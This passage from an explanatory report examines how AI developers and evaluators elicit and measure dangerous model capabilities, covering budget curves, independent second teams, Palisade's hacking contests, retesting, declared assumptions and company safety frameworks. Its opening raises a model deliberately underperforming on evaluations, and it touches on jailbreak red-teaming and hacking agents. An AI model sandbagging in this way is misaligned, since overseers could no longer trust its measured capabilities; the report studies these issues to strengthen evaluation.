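A margin also helps little if the model underperforms on purpose, because its score may be far below what it can do. In that case, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the behaviour, or to use a conservative upper bound on the score the model would have got without underperforming. The bound would be hard to calculate, because the evaluators don't know what that score would have been.

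### A score for every budget

Evaluators can publish the whole curve of success against budget instead of choosing one budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this because scores at high budgets indicate what a well-funded actor could achieve, and scores at low budgets indicate what people with little money could do. They also recommend reporting whether a higher score comes from solving new tasks or from solving the same tasks more reliably.

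In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown likewise argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety, and proposes that companies update their safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large computing budgets.

A curve covers only the spending it measures, usually on computing. An actor who used the same number of tokens with a better scaffold would be on a different curve. Evaluators also have to redraw the curve for each generation of models. In METR's 2024 tests, GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas all ten models in AISI's later hacking tests were still improving at 50 million. An evaluator who had kept the old limit would have stopped the newer models after 1% of those tokens.

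### Stating the effort and the actor

Readers can use a result more easily if they know which actor the evaluators were trying to match. Evaluators can state how many people worked on the test and for how long, which methods they tried, and what access they had. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to justify these choices by explaining how they fit that actor.

The companies' thresholds already describe some actors. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has a threshold for a well-resourced team that could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. Testers can use these descriptions to decide whom to imitate, but not to work out how many hours or tokens a fair imitation would need.

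A developer can report its elicitation effort accurately even when that effort was too small. If it reported that two people spent a week on a test meant to represent what a state could do, readers would have to decide how much to discount the result.

### A second team

A second team can try to beat the first team's result with the same model, tasks and budget. If the teams work separately, evaluators can also use the overlap between their results to estimate roughly how much both missed.

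Suppose team A gets the model to solve 30 tasks and team B gets it to solve 28, including 21 of A's. Together they have solved 37. Team B found 70% of A's tasks, so if it also found 70% of all the tasks the model could solve, the total is

30 × 28 / 21 = 40

and both teams missed about three. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by trapping animals twice and counting how many they caught both times.

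The calculation assumes that one team's success on a task doesn't make the other's more or less likely. Teams that have read the same papers will tend to solve the same easy tasks and miss the same hard ones. If they had solved 27 tasks in common instead of 21, the estimated total would be about 31, and they would wrongly conclude that they had found nearly everything. The second team should therefore use different methods, and it helps if that team wants to beat the first team's results. *We need a science of evals* reports that, days after Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Microsoft narrowly beat it with a new prompting technique.

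Anthropic has a related goal for safeguards, which is for its internal red team to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. A developer could measure its skill at eliciting capabilities in the same way.

OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it decides that a model needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Its own results inform that decision, so a model whose capabilities it has badly underestimated may be among the least likely to be tested by outsiders.

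### Prizes for better elicitation

A prize lets a developer or institute recruit teams it doesn't know. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers try bounties for safety problems, but warned that bounties were not a complete solution. In March 2025 Palisade Research tested this approach to elicitation by opening two hacking competitions to AI agents. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report the results in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

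The first competition had 20 puzzles, a 48-hour limit and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that one of its own agents would solve about half. That agent solved 14, but four of the seven AI entries solved 19. The best AI entry finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams, most of them human.

The contest exposed a gap, but Palisade could have found most of it alone, because its own second entry was one of the four agents that solved 19 puzzles. That entry was Claude Code, an off-the-shelf product, with a prompt for this kind of puzzle. The teams also entered complete agents instead of working on one shared model, so differences between models may explain some of the gap.

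The low price is also misleading. *CAI* (2025), which describes the winning agent, reports that its team earned $750 for three hours of active participation. But they had already spent about 500 hours building the agent, so the prize paid about $1.50 an hour. Another participant spent 17 hours adapting existing tools and also solved 19 puzzles. Prizes this small work only if people have already built something suitable or want to compete for other reasons.

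Palisade had expected security startups to enter for the publicity. It invited nine, but none accepted. The startup that makes CAI entered without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the invited startups already had customers or had proved themselves in bug bounty programmes.

In the second competition, which lasted several days and had 62 harder challenges, CAI solved 20 even though its team stopped actively taking part after three hours. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two, because about two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines and Palisade's software was not designed for that. If CAI had not entered, the best AI result would have been five, so a poor result in a contest can simply mean that few good teams entered.

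Open contests suit hacking puzzles better than biology tasks, which could help someone build a weapon if published. Vetting the entrants would leave fewer people to find a new method.

### Testing again

Evaluators can repeat tests on fixed dates or whenever something important changes, and each new test can include methods that were unknown at the time of the last. With tests every six months, a technique that appears at a random time goes untested for three months on average. Retesting in response to each new technique is faster, but evaluators have to know about the technique, so they will miss any that are kept secret.

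OpenAI's rules combine the two approaches. Its Preparedness Framework applies to an existing model again if the company enables fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds a significant feature that makes the earlier assessment no longer applicable. The company also monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it decides every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models.

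OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. But a new public scaffold could get much more out of a model even if its parameters stay the same, and the company might not know that unless it runs the test again.

### Declaring the assumptions

Even a repeated test supports a claim of safety only if several assumptions hold. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to list these assumptions and defend them to outside experts. For an existing model, they name three:

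- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones.
- The evaluators have elicited the model's capabilities adequately.

The second assumption fails if the model can cause the harm without the tested skill. Whether the third can be defended depends on the threat. For misuse, a developer might be able to defend it by giving evaluators more access than the public has, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model that does not refuse requests. For a model that might cause harm on its own, the developer would have to claim that evaluators had come close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify that claim.

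Writing the assumptions down also makes it harder to overlook how doubts add up. If each of the three had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all three would hold with a probability of

0.9³ ≈ 73%

Predicting the danger of future models requires seven assumptions, including that the gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability is large enough. If each assumption independently had a 90% chance of holding, all seven would hold 48% of the time.

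Under the proposal, regulators could stop development if a developer failed to list its assumptions or defend them adequately. The weakness is that the outcome depends on who judges the defence. A strict reviewer could halt almost any advanced model today, since Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions cannot yet be justified well, while a lenient one could accept a standard paragraph copied from one report to the next.

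Companies have adopted parts of this approach voluntarily. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. A new scaffold that raised the model's score by a stated amount could be such a condition. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company still describes a full safety case, a complete evidence-based argument about risk, as a goal.

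### What the companies' frameworks require

Of the three leading developers' frameworks, OpenAI's has the most specific standard for elicitation. It states which model version, settings and scaffolds to use. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations.

Anthropic relies more on argument. Its 2025 policy allowed it to release a model with existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but did not state how large that safety margin had to be. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers should instead make a strong case for safety. It acknowledges that people can differ greatly over what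 makes a good assessment. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level of capability. In the first version of its framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. This safety margin depends on how much the model has changed, so it doesn't cover new ways of using an old model. In a 2025 revision, the company added that it seeks to give models appropriate scaffolding during tests.

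Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, in the December 2025 ratings of twelve companies by Stelling and colleagues. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which a developer needs to know before it can choose a sensible margin.

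These ratings do not cover the current rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, and that the company released a substantially different version in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also newer than the ratings, and the company's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework may change its rules again.

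### Probabilities with a date

Evaluators could also publish forecasts that others can check, as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) does for software flaws. A forecast might give a 10% chance that, by 1 June 2027, someone will get a named model to solve more than half of a stated set of tasks for under $100,000. If about one in ten of an evaluator's 10% forecasts came true, readers could trust that figure.

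EPSS can learn from attacks that security companies detect every day. AI evaluators would need a register listing each past finding's model, score, budget, date and any later result. The register would also have to record how hard anyone had tried to beat each finding, because a finding that nobody challenges will stand even if it is wrong. Retesting a random sample would solve this problem.

Collecting enough data would take a long time. To check a stated 10% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, evaluators would need the outcomes of about 140 independent findings:

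1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 138

Barnett and Thiergart also warn that models may become dangerous after only a few generations, so forecasters may not have time to build a track record. Even without a track record, dated probabilities would be useful because evaluators would have to state how likely they think it is that someone will beat their result.

### Cost, false alarms and published methods

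All of this takes money and time that evaluators may not have. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release, while computing costs were soaring.

Evaluators can save money by using the margin to decide which models need more testing. Suppose a quick evaluation costs $100,000 and a thorough one $1 million. Testing 20 models thoroughly would cost $20 million. Testing all 20 quickly, and then thoroughly testing the four that came within the margin, would cost $6 million. The saving is worthwhile only if a dangerous model is unlikely to score below the margin on the quick test.

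False alarms are a more serious objection, because a wide margin can delay useful models that nobody could have made dangerous. In the earlier example, lowering the alarm threshold from 40% to 20% would stop every model that scored between those levels, including some that security teams could have used to repair their software. The delay is much shorter if an alarm leads to a further test instead of an automatic ban.

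A developer can also take some precautions whatever a model's evaluation score. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models during research, monitoring them when staff use them, and guarding against misuse after release. These measures limit the harm from underestimating a model's capabilities, but most stop working once someone else has the weights.

Publishing a better elicitation method helps attackers as well as evaluators. For example, the CAI team made the agent that had won Palisade's contest openly available, so anyone could use it. That probably added little risk, because an off-the-shelf product had solved just as many puzzles. Publishing a method that unlocked help with biological weapons would be more dangerous.

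Evaluators can instead publish the improved score and its cost, and share the method only with vetted teams. Other developers would then know that their own results might be too low, although the public could not check the claim. Evaluators who do not receive the method may keep clearing models that it would show to be dangerous, and attackers may discover it independently in the meantime. The case for sharing it quickly with other evaluators is therefore strong, even when publishing it would be reckless.
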